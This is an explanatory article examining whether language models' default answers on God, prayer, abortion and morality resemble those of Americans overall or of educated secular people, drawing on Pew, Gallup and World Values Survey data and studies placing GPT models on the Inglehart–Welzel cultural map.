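# Do language models answer like Americans or like educated secular people? Religion as a test

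## What are the two explanations, and why might religion separate them?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them about facts, but also about values and beliefs, such as how to live with a death in the family, whether abortion is ever justifiable, and whether God exists. For several years, researchers have given models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people, to see whose answers the models' answers resemble.

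Language models from American companies mostly do not sound devout, which is odd because Americans are unusually religious for people in a rich country. These companies make most of the best-known models and train them largely on English text. The Preamble's *How Religious is the US Compared to Other Countries?* reports that Americans are more likely than citizens of other developed democracies to call religion an important part of their daily lives, though the gap is shrinking.

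Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, wrote 60 everyday requests to a chatbot and several replies to each that reflected different values. To someone struggling with a loss, one reply might offer the support of faith and another might say that healing takes time. About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the replies they preferred. Americans' preferences ranged widely from traditional or religious replies to secular ones, with most people near the middle. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their scores fell almost exclusively on the secular side. Preferring a secular reply doesn't make a person secular, since a devout person may well want a neutral chatbot. But Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*,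 gave three small models from Google and Meta a survey question about God, and the models' answers also expressed less belief than Americans' answers do.

### What counts as a model's own answer

A model's answer depends on the instructions that come with the question. Companies and developers usually put hidden text, called the system prompt, before a conversation, and a user can add a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a particular kind of person. A default answer is the one a model gives when no system prompt, persona or user background specifies whose view to take. For example, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who are thinking of changing religion, tests default answers by excluding user profiles, chat history and any guidance in the system prompt.

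Studies with personas measure how well a model imitates people. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, told an American, a Polish and a Chinese model to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. None of the models did best at imitating its own country's population, and the Chinese one did worst of all on Chinese personas. But a model that imitates Poles badly might still answer like a Pole when it isn't given a persona.

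Two stages of training shape a language model's default answers. The first produces a base model, which learns to predict text and will continue a sermon as readily as an atheist pamphlet. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, people's ratings of its replies and written principles. A secular lean could enter in the first stage if the text over-represents secular writers, or in the second if the raters and the principles favour secular replies.

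### The two hypotheses

The national-American hypothesis holds that a language model's default answers reflect the values of the American population as a whole. If it is right, the model's answers should be closer to those of a representative sample of Americans than to those of any foreign population or narrower group, on God and prayer as much as on free speech. The hypothesis fails if default answers on religion are consistently more secular than the American average and nothing peculiar to machines explains the gap.

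The educated-secular hypothesis is that a model's default answers reflect educated, secular, mostly liberal people, whatever their country. It contains two independent claims. A model should resemble secular American graduates more than Americans in general, and it should resemble secular graduates in Sweden or France about as closely as those in America. If the resemblance were much weaker outside America, the hypothesis as stated would be wrong, and "educated secular Americans" would be the better description.

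Much of the existing evidence compares models only with different groups of Americans. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, cite the finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models' opinions on American public policy align with those of younger, college-educated, liberal Americans. That counts against the national-American hypothesis. It doesn't show whether models answer like Swedes, because the human answers all came from surveys of the American public.

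### Why most value questions cannot tell them apart

Suppose a model says that people should be free to choose how they live and that democracy is a good way to run a country. The average American and a secular professor in Stockholm would both agree. Both explanations predict this answer, so it doesn't help us tell which one is right.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared 20 models with American and Chinese participants. All 20, including those from China, answered more like the Americans, even when the researchers gave them a Chinese identity or questioned them in Chinese. On the study's questionnaire about moral foundations, much of the resemblance came from the items on care for others, which Americans and models both rated far higher than the Chinese participants did. These results fit the national-American hypothesis, but because the study compared only two countries,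 the same pattern could also appear if the models resembled secular Europeans. The study describes the models' outlook as a "liberal, American perspective", which combines terms from both hypotheses.

The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, helps to show which questions might do better. Its researchers, following the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, summarise national differences in values on a map with two axes. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), they built the map using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together across countries. One axis runs from survival values (security, conformity, distrust) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, participation). The other, the traditional–secular axis, runs from religion, deference to authority, national pride and absolute moral rules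 to a secular and rational outlook.

The two hypotheses make largely the same predictions on the self-expression axis. *Measuring the Machine* reports that a country's self-expression score correlates at about 0.83 to 0.90 with indices of democracy, so established democracies, including America and Sweden, tend to sit at the same end. The predictions differ on the traditional–secular axis. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists survey items behind this axis, including how important God is in the respondent's life, whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence, and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Americans as a whole differ from secular graduates on these matters.

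The axes are only a rough guide to choosing questions. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable counts toward the survival and self-expression axis, although religious belief plainly affects how people answer it. And some questions about religion discriminate poorly between whole countries. According to the Preamble, Americans are about as likely as people in other developed countries to name a religion they belong to, but they differ in how much religion matters to them and whether they pray. A question is discriminating if the two hypotheses predict clearly different answers to it, wherever it falls on the map.

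Czolgowski and Iyasele summarise a study in which Tao and colleagues put five of OpenAI's GPT models on this map and found them close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. That group includes both the United States and Sweden, the two countries we want to tell apart.

Overall scores add to the problem because they can hide how a model answers questions about religion. Many studies report an alignment score, a single number for how closely a model's survey answers match a group's. In a version that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, the researcher measures how far the model's answers to each question would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's, divides by the largest possible distance, and subtracts the result from one. The alignment score is the average over all questions. If a model matched Americans perfectly on 95 questions but missed by half the scale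 on five about religion, it would score 0.975. A reader who saw only that number would conclude that the model answers like Americans, and would not see the difference on the questions that matter here.

### Berger's secular subculture

The idea of a secular class that spans countries is much older than language models. Its best-known version appears in Peter Berger's *The Desecularization of the World* (1999). Berger, a sociologist of religion at Boston University, had once accepted the theory that modern societies inevitably lose their faith, but he came to think it was mistaken. He argued that the world was as religious as ever, except in Western Europe and among an "international subculture" of people with a Western kind of university education, particularly in the social sciences or the humanities. Berger wrote that the members of this subculture were few but remarkably alike everywhere,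 and that they controlled the institutions that supply a society's official account of reality, above all the schools and universities, the mass media and the upper levels of the law.

The passage had already appeared, nearly word for word, in Berger's *Secularism in retreat* (1996). The 1999 version adds an illustration in which a secular European intellectual feels at home at the University of Texas faculty club, then meets Austin's Sunday morning traffic and turns on the car radio. On a 2005 panel, published in Pew Research Center's *Secular Europe and Religious America* (2005), Berger likewise said of the "faculty club culture" of the United States that as long as one moves within it, "you may as well be in Europe." This is close to the educated-secular hypothesis about models, which assumes that secular graduates on both sides of the Atlantic give much the same answers.

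Berger is also credited with a joke, usually worded as "America is a nation of Indians ruled by Swedes", in which India stands for the most religious country and Sweden for the least. The line is not in the 1999 chapter. In Pew Research Center's conference transcript *Religion in a Globalizing World* (2006), Berger describes the United States as "an Indian society with a Swedish cultural elite". In BU Today's *Peter Berger and the Making of a Sociologist* (2011), Berger recalled having written that America is "a country of Indians with a Swedish elite", but did not say where.

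The difference in wording matters because critics have attacked the word "ruled". The Christian Science Monitor's *A nation of religious illiterates* objected that the president was a born-again Christian. First Things' *Of Swedes and Indians* pointed out that nearly 91 percent of members of Congress called themselves Christian, compared with 71 percent of the public. Both are fair objections to the popular version, but they don't apply to Berger's, which was about professors, journalists and judges. The cultural elite is also the relevant one for language models, because professors and journalists write a lot of the text that models learn from, while members of Congress write very little.

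Berger's account is only a sociologist's observation, offered in a few paragraphs without figures, and he declined to speculate there about why this kind of education should go with unbelief. He also noted that the Islamic revival was strong among people with Western-style higher education, and that in Egypt and Turkey many daughters of secularized professionals had taken up the veil. Education alone therefore does not make people secular, and a test that compared models with all graduates, including believers, would fail to isolate the group that the hypothesis is about.

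Western Europe also makes the two explanations hard to separate, because its whole population is fairly secular. A model that answers like the average Swede might resemble Swedes as a nation, or it might resemble secular graduates everywhere, including in Sweden. The second explanation is more natural, since a company in California has no obvious reason to produce a model with specifically Swedish values. But it is still a guess until someone compares graduates and non-graduates within the same countries.

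### Two explanations that involve no secular outlook

A model could also give secular answers for reasons that have little to do with whose values it reflects. These reasons matter for the test because a defender of the national-American hypothesis could use them to explain every secular answer.

One explanation is professional habit. A doctor, a school counsellor or a bank clerk may go to church every Sunday but never mention God to a client, and post-training teaches models to behave much like these professionals. Wingate and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that safety policies and default response patterns may favour "secular, therapeutic, or procedural advice". They add that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on how their models should behave hardly mention religion. Professional habit would explain why a model leaves prayer out of its advice to a widow, but not why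 it gives a secular answer to someone who asks outright whether morality depends on God.

The other explanation is that a model, as a machine, declines to claim a faith. A first-person question such as "How often do you pray?" assumes that the respondent has a life in which they could pray. A model may answer "never" because it is software. The effect may extend beyond questions about the model's own life, since Kim and colleagues found that training models not to claim a mind also lowers their professed belief in God. Being software matters much less when the question is whether abortion can be justified, because one can hold a view on that without having a body or a church.

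Each explanation is compatible with either hypothesis, so a secular answer is stronger evidence when neither explanation could easily have produced it. This makes questions about what is right more useful than questions about the respondent's habits.

### The surveys

Four sources supply most of the human answers with which researchers compare models:

- The World Values Survey has questioned representative national samples since 1981, in more than 90 countries, on subjects from religion and gender roles to democracy and the economy.
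- The General Social Survey has asked American adults about their beliefs, behaviour and background since 1972.
- The European Social Survey has interviewed people across Europe roughly every two years since 2002.
- Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation in Washington, polls Americans and people in many other countries, and religion is one of its main subjects.

Polls on religion can give different figures when they word the question differently. The Preamble reports that 49 percent of Americans told Gallup that religion is an important part of their daily life, while 38 percent told Pew that it is very important in their lives. Because such similar questions can produce an eleven-point gap, comparing a model with a population means little unless both answered the same question in the same words.

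## What would each explanation predict on faith, prayer, abortion and morality?

The national-American hypothesis predicts that a model's answers will match those in any good poll of American adults. The educated-secular hypothesis is harder to put into numbers, because pollsters don't publish results for educated, secular, mostly liberal people across several countries. The nearest substitutes are American graduates, American liberals, Americans without a religion, and the whole populations of Western European countries. None of these is exactly the right group, and they differ a good deal from one another on religion.

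Most of the American figures come from Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study, which surveyed 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) report in *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* that 62 percent of Americans call themselves Christian, 7 percent belong to another religion and 29 percent have none. Pollsters call people without a religion "unaffiliated", or "nones". Fewer than four in ten nones are atheists or agnostics. The rest describe their religion as "nothing in particular", and about a quarter of those say religion is at least somewhat important to them.

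### Belief in God

Belief in God separates Americans from most Western Europeans more clearly than any other question with figures for both. Evans (2026), in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary*, puts Pew's figures on belief beside people's answers to a question about morality:

| Country | Believe in God (%) | Say one must believe in God to be moral (%) |
|---|---|---|
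| United States | 78 | 31 |
| Italy | 74 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 22 |
| Spain | 57 | 15 |
| Germany | 56 | 21 |
| France | 53 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 49 | 18 |
| Sweden | 33 | 10 |

Pew collected the figures on belief in 2023 and 2024 and those on morality in 2025.

The national-American hypothesis firmly predicts that a model will profess belief in God, or at least lean towards it, since nearly four in five Americans believe. A model that answered like the average Western European would be harder to recognise, because more than half of people in Britain, Spain, Germany and France also believe in God. Sweden is the only country in the table where believers are a small minority. A flat denial of God would therefore be untypical even of most European populations, and would point to a secular group within them.

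Unbelief would be untypical of many secular Americans too. Bill Donohue, in *The State of Religion in America*, a summary of the Pew study for a Catholic advocacy group, notes that a majority of nones believe in God or a universal spirit. Pew's phrase is broader than "God" alone, and 83 percent of all Americans accept it. The educated-secular hypothesis predicts doubt or unbelief only if "secular" means something stricter than having no religion.

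Americans differ more in how certain they are about God than in whether they believe. Among all adults, 83 percent believe in God or a universal spirit. Smith and colleagues found that 54 percent believe with absolute certainty. According to Pew Research Center's *Religiousness varies a lot by race among Democrats, relatively little among Republicans*, the share who are absolutely certain is 66 percent for Republicans, 41 percent for Democrats and 29 percent for White Democrats. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported the 29 percent as the share of White Democrats who believe in God at all, which would make them less likely to believe than Swedes. A researcher who compares a model's "yes, probably" with the 54 percent figure instead of the 83 percent figure will make the same mistake.

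### The importance of religion

When Pew asks how important religion is in people's lives, 38 percent of Americans answer "very", 26 percent "somewhat" and 35 percent "not too" or "not at all". Among nones, 81 percent answer "not too" or "not at all" and 4 percent answer "very". The educated-secular hypothesis clearly predicts that a model will call religion unimportant. The national-American prediction is vaguer because almost two-thirds of Americans find religion at least somewhat important, but no single answer has a majority.

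Liberals lie in between. Pew's newest figure for them on this question is from 2014, when 36 percent called religion very important, according to Pew Research Center's *Importance of religion in one's life among liberals*. In the 2023–24 study, 28 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans said the same.

Gallup, the polling company, asks nearly the same question as Pew and gets a higher figure. In Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels*, 47 percent of Americans in 2025 said that religion was very important to them, nine points more than in Pew's study. Part of the difference probably comes from how the two organisations conduct their polls. Gallup interviews people by telephone, while most of Pew's respondents fill in a form online or on paper, and Smith and colleagues found that people are somewhat readier to call religion very important when they speak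 to a live interviewer. When a language model picks an option from a written list, the task is closer to filling in Pew's form. Comparing the model with Gallup's figure would make it look further from Americans than comparing it with Pew's.

### Prayer

In the 2023–24 study, 44 percent of Americans said they pray at least once a day, down from 58 percent in 2007. Pew Research Center (2025) judges the two figures comparable, although a parallel telephone survey gave a result about three points higher than the main survey. Daily prayer is less common among Democrats (35 percent), especially White Democrats (24 percent). It also falls somewhat with education, from 50 percent among less educated Americans to 39 percent among those with a postgraduate degree, according to Baptist News Global's report on the same study.

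Most Americans therefore don't pray every day, and a model that said it didn't would be giving the same answer as most Americans, most Democrats and most people with postgraduate degrees. The question is useful only if it offers a range of answers, because "I seldom or never pray" is much more secular than "not every day". The national-American hypothesis would then predict at least occasional prayer. The Landscape Study covers only Americans, so it has no European figure to compare with the 44 percent, but the comparison of developed countries in *The Preamble* found that people in the other countries prayed less than Americans.

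### Abortion

Pollsters ask about abortion in two ways that are easy to confuse. The World Values Survey asks whether abortion is ever justifiable, which is a moral question, while Pew asks whether it should be legal. A person may think abortion is wrong and still not want it banned.

Americans' answers to Pew's abortion question vary widely with how religious they are. Smith and colleagues sorted Americans into four groups by how often they pray and attend services, how firmly they believe in God and how important religion is to them. In the least religious group, 9 percent want abortion to be illegal in most or all cases. The share rises to 23 and 39 percent in the middle two groups and 63 percent in the most religious group. Among White Americans the gap is wider, with 8 percent in the least religious group and 72 percent in the most religious.

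Ideology matters about as much. In the same study, according to Baptist News Global, 90 percent of liberals, 74 percent of moderates and 34 percent of conservatives want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. Pew's four religiousness groups are roughly equal in size, so averaging them implies that close to two-thirds of all Americans want abortion to be mostly legal and about a third want it to be mostly illegal.

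The most familiar abortion question is a poor test because both hypotheses predict that a model will support legal abortion, as most Americans and nearly all liberals do. Opposition would be more informative, since about a third of Americans but only a tenth of liberals oppose it. The strength of a model's support would also be more informative, but the question doesn't allow degrees. The World Values Survey item is a better choice because it does, and it also has European answers for comparison.

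### Morality with and without God

Americans have become less likely to say that morality requires belief in God. In a 2002 telephone poll, according to Evans, 58 percent said that belief in God was necessary for being moral and having good values, and 40 percent said it was not. Until 2011, opinion was either closely divided or leaned towards "necessary". Since 2014 a majority has said it is not necessary, and in 2025 the split was 68 percent to 31. Some of the older polls were done by telephone, but Pew compared telephone polling with the newer method in 2014 and found no major difference for this question.

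Twenty years ago, asking whether morality requires belief in God might have separated the two hypotheses well, but both now predict the same answer. Baptist News Global reports that 14 percent of liberals, 28 percent of moderates and 43 percent of conservatives think belief is necessary, so even most conservatives side with the secular view. *Religion and views of right and wrong* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) found that the most religious Americans are about evenly divided. Among religious groups, it singles out members of the historically Black Protestant churches, 57 percent of whom think morality requires belief.

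A question about sources of moral guidance leaves more room for disagreement. In the same study, 53 percent of Americans said religious teachings are extremely or very important to them when they decide between right and wrong, as did 94 percent of the highly religious. Far more Americans gave weight to common sense and experience (93 percent), logic and reason (92 percent) and scientific information (75 percent). A model that reflected Americans as a whole would mention religion as one guide among several, usually not the main one. The study also asked whether right and wrong depend on the situation, but this is a weak test because 55 percent of all Americans and 69 percent of nones said they often do.

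A question Gallup asked Americans in May 2026 works better: whether it would be positive or negative for society if more Americans were religious. *Americans Still Say More Religiosity Would Benefit U.S.* reports that 65 percent said positive and 22 percent negative. Nonreligious people were the only major group to disagree, with 55 percent saying negative and 27 percent positive. The American majority and the secular majority therefore give opposite answers, and the question isn't about the respondent's own life. But Gallup interviewed only 1,001 people, so the results for subgroups are rough, and Europeans have not answered the question, since it is about America. Democrats and people with postgraduate education also leaned towards "positive", with 51 percent in each group, so a model that answered "negative" would resemble nonreligious Americans rather than liberals or the highly educated.

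### Educated and secular are different things

The educated-secular hypothesis pairs education with secularity, but the two are only loosely linked in America. Pew Research Center's *In America, Does More Education Equal Less Religion?* (2017) used 2014 interviews with more than 35,000 people. Among college graduates, 46 percent said religion was very important to them, compared with 58 percent of people with no more than a high school education. Graduates were also less likely to pray daily and to be certain of God's existence. But about the same share of each group attended services weekly, 36 percent of graduates and 37 percent of those with a high school education or less.

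The overall difference combines different patterns among Christians and nones. Among Christians, 70 percent of graduates and 71 percent of those who had not gone to college had a high level of religious commitment, which Pew measured by combining attendance, prayer, belief and the importance of religion. Evangelical graduates were, if anything, more committed than other evangelicals. Among nones, 36 percent of those with a high school education or less were certain that God exists, compared with 15 percent of graduates.

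By 2023–24 the link with education had not strengthened, while the political divide was wide. The table compares the two, using data from Smith and colleagues for affiliation, Baptist News Global and Pew's analysis by party for prayer, and the detailed results in Gallup (2026) for society.

| Measure | By education (%) | By politics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Has no religion | Graduates 31, others 29 | Liberals 51, conservatives 13 |
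| Is Christian | Graduates 58, others 64 | Liberals 37, conservatives 82 |
| Prays daily | Postgraduates 39, less educated 50 | Democrats 35, Republicans 52 |
| Thinks more religion would be good for society | Graduates 60, high school or less 72 | Democrats 51, Republicans 94 |

The political gap is larger in every row, and on affiliation it is many times larger. Ideology also divides people with about the same education. In a survey of college students that the political scientist Ryan Burge analysed, 32 percent of conservatives and 8 percent of liberals attended services weekly, according to The Christian Post's *Students at Harvard, Yale less likely to identify as Protestant*. Burge's *Are The Most Educated Really The Least Religious?* finds that the most educated Americans are the most likely to have a religious affiliation. Pew's figures differ, with graduates two points more likely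 to have no religion, but neither result supports the idea that a degree makes Americans drop their religion.

Liberal views and secularism go together. That is enough for predicting a model's answers, but it doesn't show that liberal views make people secular. Some social scientists think that liberals left their churches because religion had become associated with conservative politics, and Smith and colleagues note that people may also change their politics to fit their religion.

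But they don't go together for everyone. Three-quarters of Black Democrats are certain that God exists, a higher share than among Republicans. Age matters too. Only 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 24 pray daily, compared with 58 percent of those aged 74 and over. A model that had picked up the outlook of young people on the internet would therefore look fairly secular even if none of them had been to university.

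We can infer little about a model's answers on religion from its resemblance to "college graduates", because more than half of American graduates are Christian. Most of the hypothesis's predictions on these questions depend on its "secular" part, which risks circularity. People selected for their lack of religion will naturally say that religion is unimportant to them, so it is hardly a discovery if a model that gives the same answer matches them. The educated and liberal parts of the hypothesis need separate support, from questions that don't define the group, such as those on abortion, and from comparisons between secular people with and without degrees.

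### Where Americans split evenly

The national-American prediction also depends on the year of the poll. In *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World*, Gallup reports that the share of Americans who say religion is an important part of their daily life fell from 66 percent in 2015 to 49 percent in 2025. Since 2007, only 14 of the more than 160 countries Gallup has polled have seen a drop of more than 15 points within any ten years.

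In 2015, two-thirds of Americans answered "yes" to this question, so a model that answered "no" would have disagreed with most of them. Today Americans are split about evenly, and the hypothesis that a model shares the population's values no longer predicts either answer. At most, it predicts that the model will be undecided or will give each answer about half the time.

The even split is also less distinctively American than it looks. Across the 38 mostly wealthy OECD countries, the median share of people who called religion important in daily life was 36 percent in 2024. The gap between the United States and that median is the narrowest Gallup has recorded. On this question, Americans now resemble the Irish, Italians and Poles.

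Researchers who compare a new model with old survey data will therefore overestimate how far it is from Americans today. This error may not be growing at the moment, because Pew's figures for daily prayer have stayed between 44 and 46 percent since 2021, and the Christian share of the population has stayed between 60 and 64 percent since 2019. But younger Americans are much less religious than the older Americans they are replacing, so the decline could well resume.

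### How much one answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer favours one explanation over another. It is the share of one group that gives the answer divided by the share of the other group that gives it. If the ratio is 1, the answer is equally common in both groups and favours neither explanation.

Suppose a model answers that religion is not important in its life. In Pew's study, 81 percent of nones and 35 percent of all Americans gave such an answer, a ratio of about 2.3. Someone who had thought the model equally likely to answer like a none or like a random American would now put the odds at 2.3 to 1 in favour of the none, a probability of about 70 percent. Answering that religion is very important would be much stronger evidence in the other direction. Only 4 percent of nones say this, compared with 38 percent of Americans, a ratio of 9.5 in favour of the random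 American.

The same calculation shows which secular answers are worth most:

| Secular answer | Secular or liberal group (%) | All Americans (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I do not believe in God | Swedes, 67 | 22 | 3.0 |
| More religion would be bad for society | Nonreligious Americans, 55 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Religion is not important in my life | Nones, 81 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Abortion should mostly be legal | Liberals, 90 | about 65 | 1.4 |
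| One can be moral without believing in God | Liberals, 86 | 68 | 1.3 |

The figures on God, and the one for liberals on morality, count everyone who did not give the religious answer, including a few people who gave no answer. The comparison groups also vary, so the ratios are only a rough ranking. Still, secular answers on abortion and morality are clearly weak evidence. No single answer in the table comes close to showing which explanation is right.

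In Pew's study, 88 percent of nones seldom or never attend services, compared with 49 percent of Americans, a ratio of 1.8. And 77 percent of nones say the Bible is not important in their lives, compared with 37 percent of Americans, a ratio of 2.1. Multiplying these ratios by the 2.3 for the importance of religion would give odds of almost 9 to 1, but only if the answers were independent within each group.

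That result is wrong, because multiplication is valid only if, within each group, people's answers to one question are unrelated to their answers to the others. If this were true of Americans, the share who gave all three secular answers would be 35 percent of 49 percent of 37 percent, or about 6 percent. But atheists and agnostics alone make up 11 percent of adults, and at least nine in ten of them give the secular answer to each question. Someone who finds religion unimportant is also unlikely to attend services every week. For four questions, on prayer, belief, the importance of religion and attendance, Smith and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.865. This statistic approaches 1 when the questions measure much the same thing.

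The true odds in the example can't reach 4 to 1, because nones make up 29 percent of Americans. If every none gave a certain set of answers, at least 29 percent of Americans would give it too, so a none could be at most 1 divided by 0.29, or about 3.4, times as likely to give those answers as a random American. The limit would be the same if only half of nones gave them, because at least 14.5 percent of Americans would then do so. Asking more questions about religion doesn't raise the limit.

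### Why a model is not a random American

This limit would make the national-American hypothesis almost impossible to refute, because its defenders could always say that the model happens to answer like one of the 29 percent. But the hypothesis is that default answers reflect the values of the whole population, and a model trained on text by millions of people is not comparable to one randomly chosen American.

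On one reading of the hypothesis that models answer like Americans, a model gives the typical American answer. It should then express some belief in God, call religion at least somewhat important and agree that a more religious country would be better. It should also support legal abortion and agree that atheists can be moral. Reliably secular answers on the first three points would be strong evidence against this reading, even though many Americans would give them too.

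On the other reading, a model's answers should vary as Americans' answers do. If asked a hundred times how important religion is, it should answer "very" about 38 times, "somewhat" 26 times and "not too" or "not at all" 35 times. A model that gave the same answer every time would fail this test, but that would not be evidence for the educated-secular hypothesis, because the model would also fail to match Swedes, liberals or any other group whose members disagree.

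A thousand answers from one model show how consistent its response is, but they are not the opinions of a thousand people, and a margin of error that treats them that way will be far too small. Different models aren't independent respondents either. Nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested fell on the secular side, but this may have a single cause, because developers train the models on overlapping text with similar methods. Likelihood ratios are still useful for choosing questions, since they show where the groups differ most, but they don't give the probability that a model is "really" American or secular.

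### Secular Americans or Europeans?

Even a clear result against the national-American hypothesis would not show which secular people a model resembles, because different groups can give similar answers about morality. Among American liberals, 14 percent think that morality requires belief in God, compared with 10 percent of Swedes. In an earlier round of Pew Research Center surveys, about nine in ten Americans for whom religion is unimportant said that morality does not require belief in God, according to Religion News Service. Pew found that nine in ten Swedes agreed. So did 86 percent of Swedes who belong to a religion, according to the text of Pew's report on the website Portside.

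The last figure makes it harder to use this question to identify a secular class that spans countries. Religious Swedes give the secular answer about as often as American liberals do, so the answer marks someone as Swedish about as well as it marks them as secular. A model that rejects the average American view by separating morality from God could resemble an American liberal, a Swedish atheist or a Swedish churchgoer, so its answer would not show that it is European.

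To tell secular Americans from secular Europeans, a question would have to divide people by country more than by religion or politics, so that American liberals answered like American conservatives and unlike secular Europeans. Asking people both whether they are Christian and how important religion is to them might come close. Gallup reports that the share of Americans who identify as Christian is now similar to that in Britain, Germany, Finland and Denmark, although religion plays a smaller part in daily life there. Only 37 percent of American liberals identify as Christian. People who call themselves Christian but attach little importance to religion may therefore be more typical of northern Europe than of liberal America. However, the first question is hard to put to a language model, because a model doesn't belong to a religion.

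Other subjects look more promising, including whether the state may punish insulting speech, whether citizens should be free to own guns, and whether success in life comes mainly from hard work. A researcher would first have to check that liberal Americans and secular Europeans disagree on these subjects, ideally by comparing graduates in both places. Another candidate is how people judge the morals of their fellow citizens, because Americans in Pew's 2025 survey were especially likely to view theirs as morally bad. The question would have to be about people in general, since a model has no fellow citizens.

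## How do models answer questions about God, prayer and the importance of religion?

Researchers usually ask a language model about God as one of ten questions from the World Values Survey, then publish the combined answers as a single point on the survey's cultural map. How they calculate that point determines whether readers can learn anything about religion from it.

### How ten answers become a point

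Most of the questions behind the traditional–secular axis aren't about religion. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart’s values* lists five:

- How important is God in your life, from 1 to 10?
- Is abortion always justified, never justified or something in between?
- How proud are you of your nationality?
- Would greater respect for authority be a good thing, a bad thing, or do you not mind?
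- Which qualities should children learn at home?

In the last question, respondents choose up to five of eleven qualities. Obedience and religious faith count towards the traditional end of the axis, and independence and determination towards the secular end. The other seven, such as good manners and imagination, don't count. Religion is the whole subject of one of the five questions and a small part of this one. None of the five is about prayer, worship or life after death.

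In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) explain how to turn the answers into a position. They took 393,536 responses that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart collected in 112 countries between 2005 and 2022. They standardised each answer by subtracting the question's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, so a question with ten options doesn't outweigh one with three.

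They then applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most from person to person, and then a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A final rotation of the two axes gives each question, as far as the data allow, a large weight on one axis and a small weight on the other. A respondent's position on the traditional–secular axis is:

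secular score = 1.61 × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) − 0.01

Each z is a standardised answer and each w is that question's weight. The two constants only set the scale. Scores near zero are average for the whole survey, positive scores are secular and negative scores are traditional. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

The map's two axes account for 39 percent of the variation among individuals in the data that Tao and colleagues used. According to a page from KTH, a Swedish technical university, they account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries. The map therefore summarizes countries better than individuals, which matters because researchers place a model on it as if it were one person.

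To place a model, Tao and colleagues told it that it was "an average human being" and asked it to reply to each question with only the answer. They repeated this with other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". They standardised the model's answers using the human averages, applied the human weights, and averaged the resulting positions.

The instruction names no country or religion, so these are close to default answers, but its wording isn't quite neutral. A model that took "average human being" literally would give answers near the middle of the map, so a position far from the middle is more informative than it would be without that phrase. The instruction also tells the model that it is human, which should make it less likely to answer that God is unimportant to it because it is software.

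### Secular on the map, devout about God

A model can get a secular score without giving a secular answer about God. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score were the average of the answers to the five questions above. A model answers that God is very important, which makes it one standard deviation more religious than average on the only question wholly about religion. On each of the other four, it is one standard deviation more secular than average: it accepts abortion, expresses little national pride, sees no need for more respect for authority, and wants children to be independent. Its score is (4 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.6 standard deviations on the secular side.

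A model could easily give some secular answers simply because it is a machine. It has no nationality, but if it says that it is "not at all proud" of its nationality, the answer counts as secular. Leaving religious faith off the list of qualities to encourage in children is also weaker evidence of secularism than it seems, because every respondent has to leave out at least six of the eleven qualities.

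The opposite can happen too. A model that favoured authority and national pride could look traditional while attaching no importance to God.

### GPT models and their nearest countries

Tao and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. For four of them, the paper names the countries that lay nearest on the map:

| Model | Nearest countries, with distance |
|---|---|
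| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21 |

For scale, GPT-4o was 4.10 from Jordan, the country furthest from it. Much of the discussion of this study has focused on these large distances, because they show that the models represent people in Africa and the Middle East badly. But they don't help us choose between the two hypotheses, since a model that resembled either Americans or Swedes would be far from Jordan.

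GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden, so it could differ from Sweden by at most 0.24 on either axis. Its overall score was therefore about as secular as that of Sweden, where only a third of people believe in God. The United States isn't among the nearest countries for any of the four models. The summary that the models resemble "English-speaking and Protestant European countries" is accurate, but the English-speaking countries in the table are Australia and New Zealand. This is evidence against the hypothesis that models answer like Americans, though we can't tell from the distances how the models answered the question about God.

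The models are unlikely to have picked up the values of any particular European nation. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it had been born in Finland and lived there, its distance from real Finns grew to 2.43, from 0.20 when the prompt didn't mention Finland.

All five models leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts, but both hypotheses predict the same thing on that axis. The traditional–secular axis could tell the hypotheses apart, and there the models' results varied. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the world average, and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. That last description is hard to reconcile with the table, where GPT-4-turbo's nearest neighbours are the Netherlands and Switzerland.

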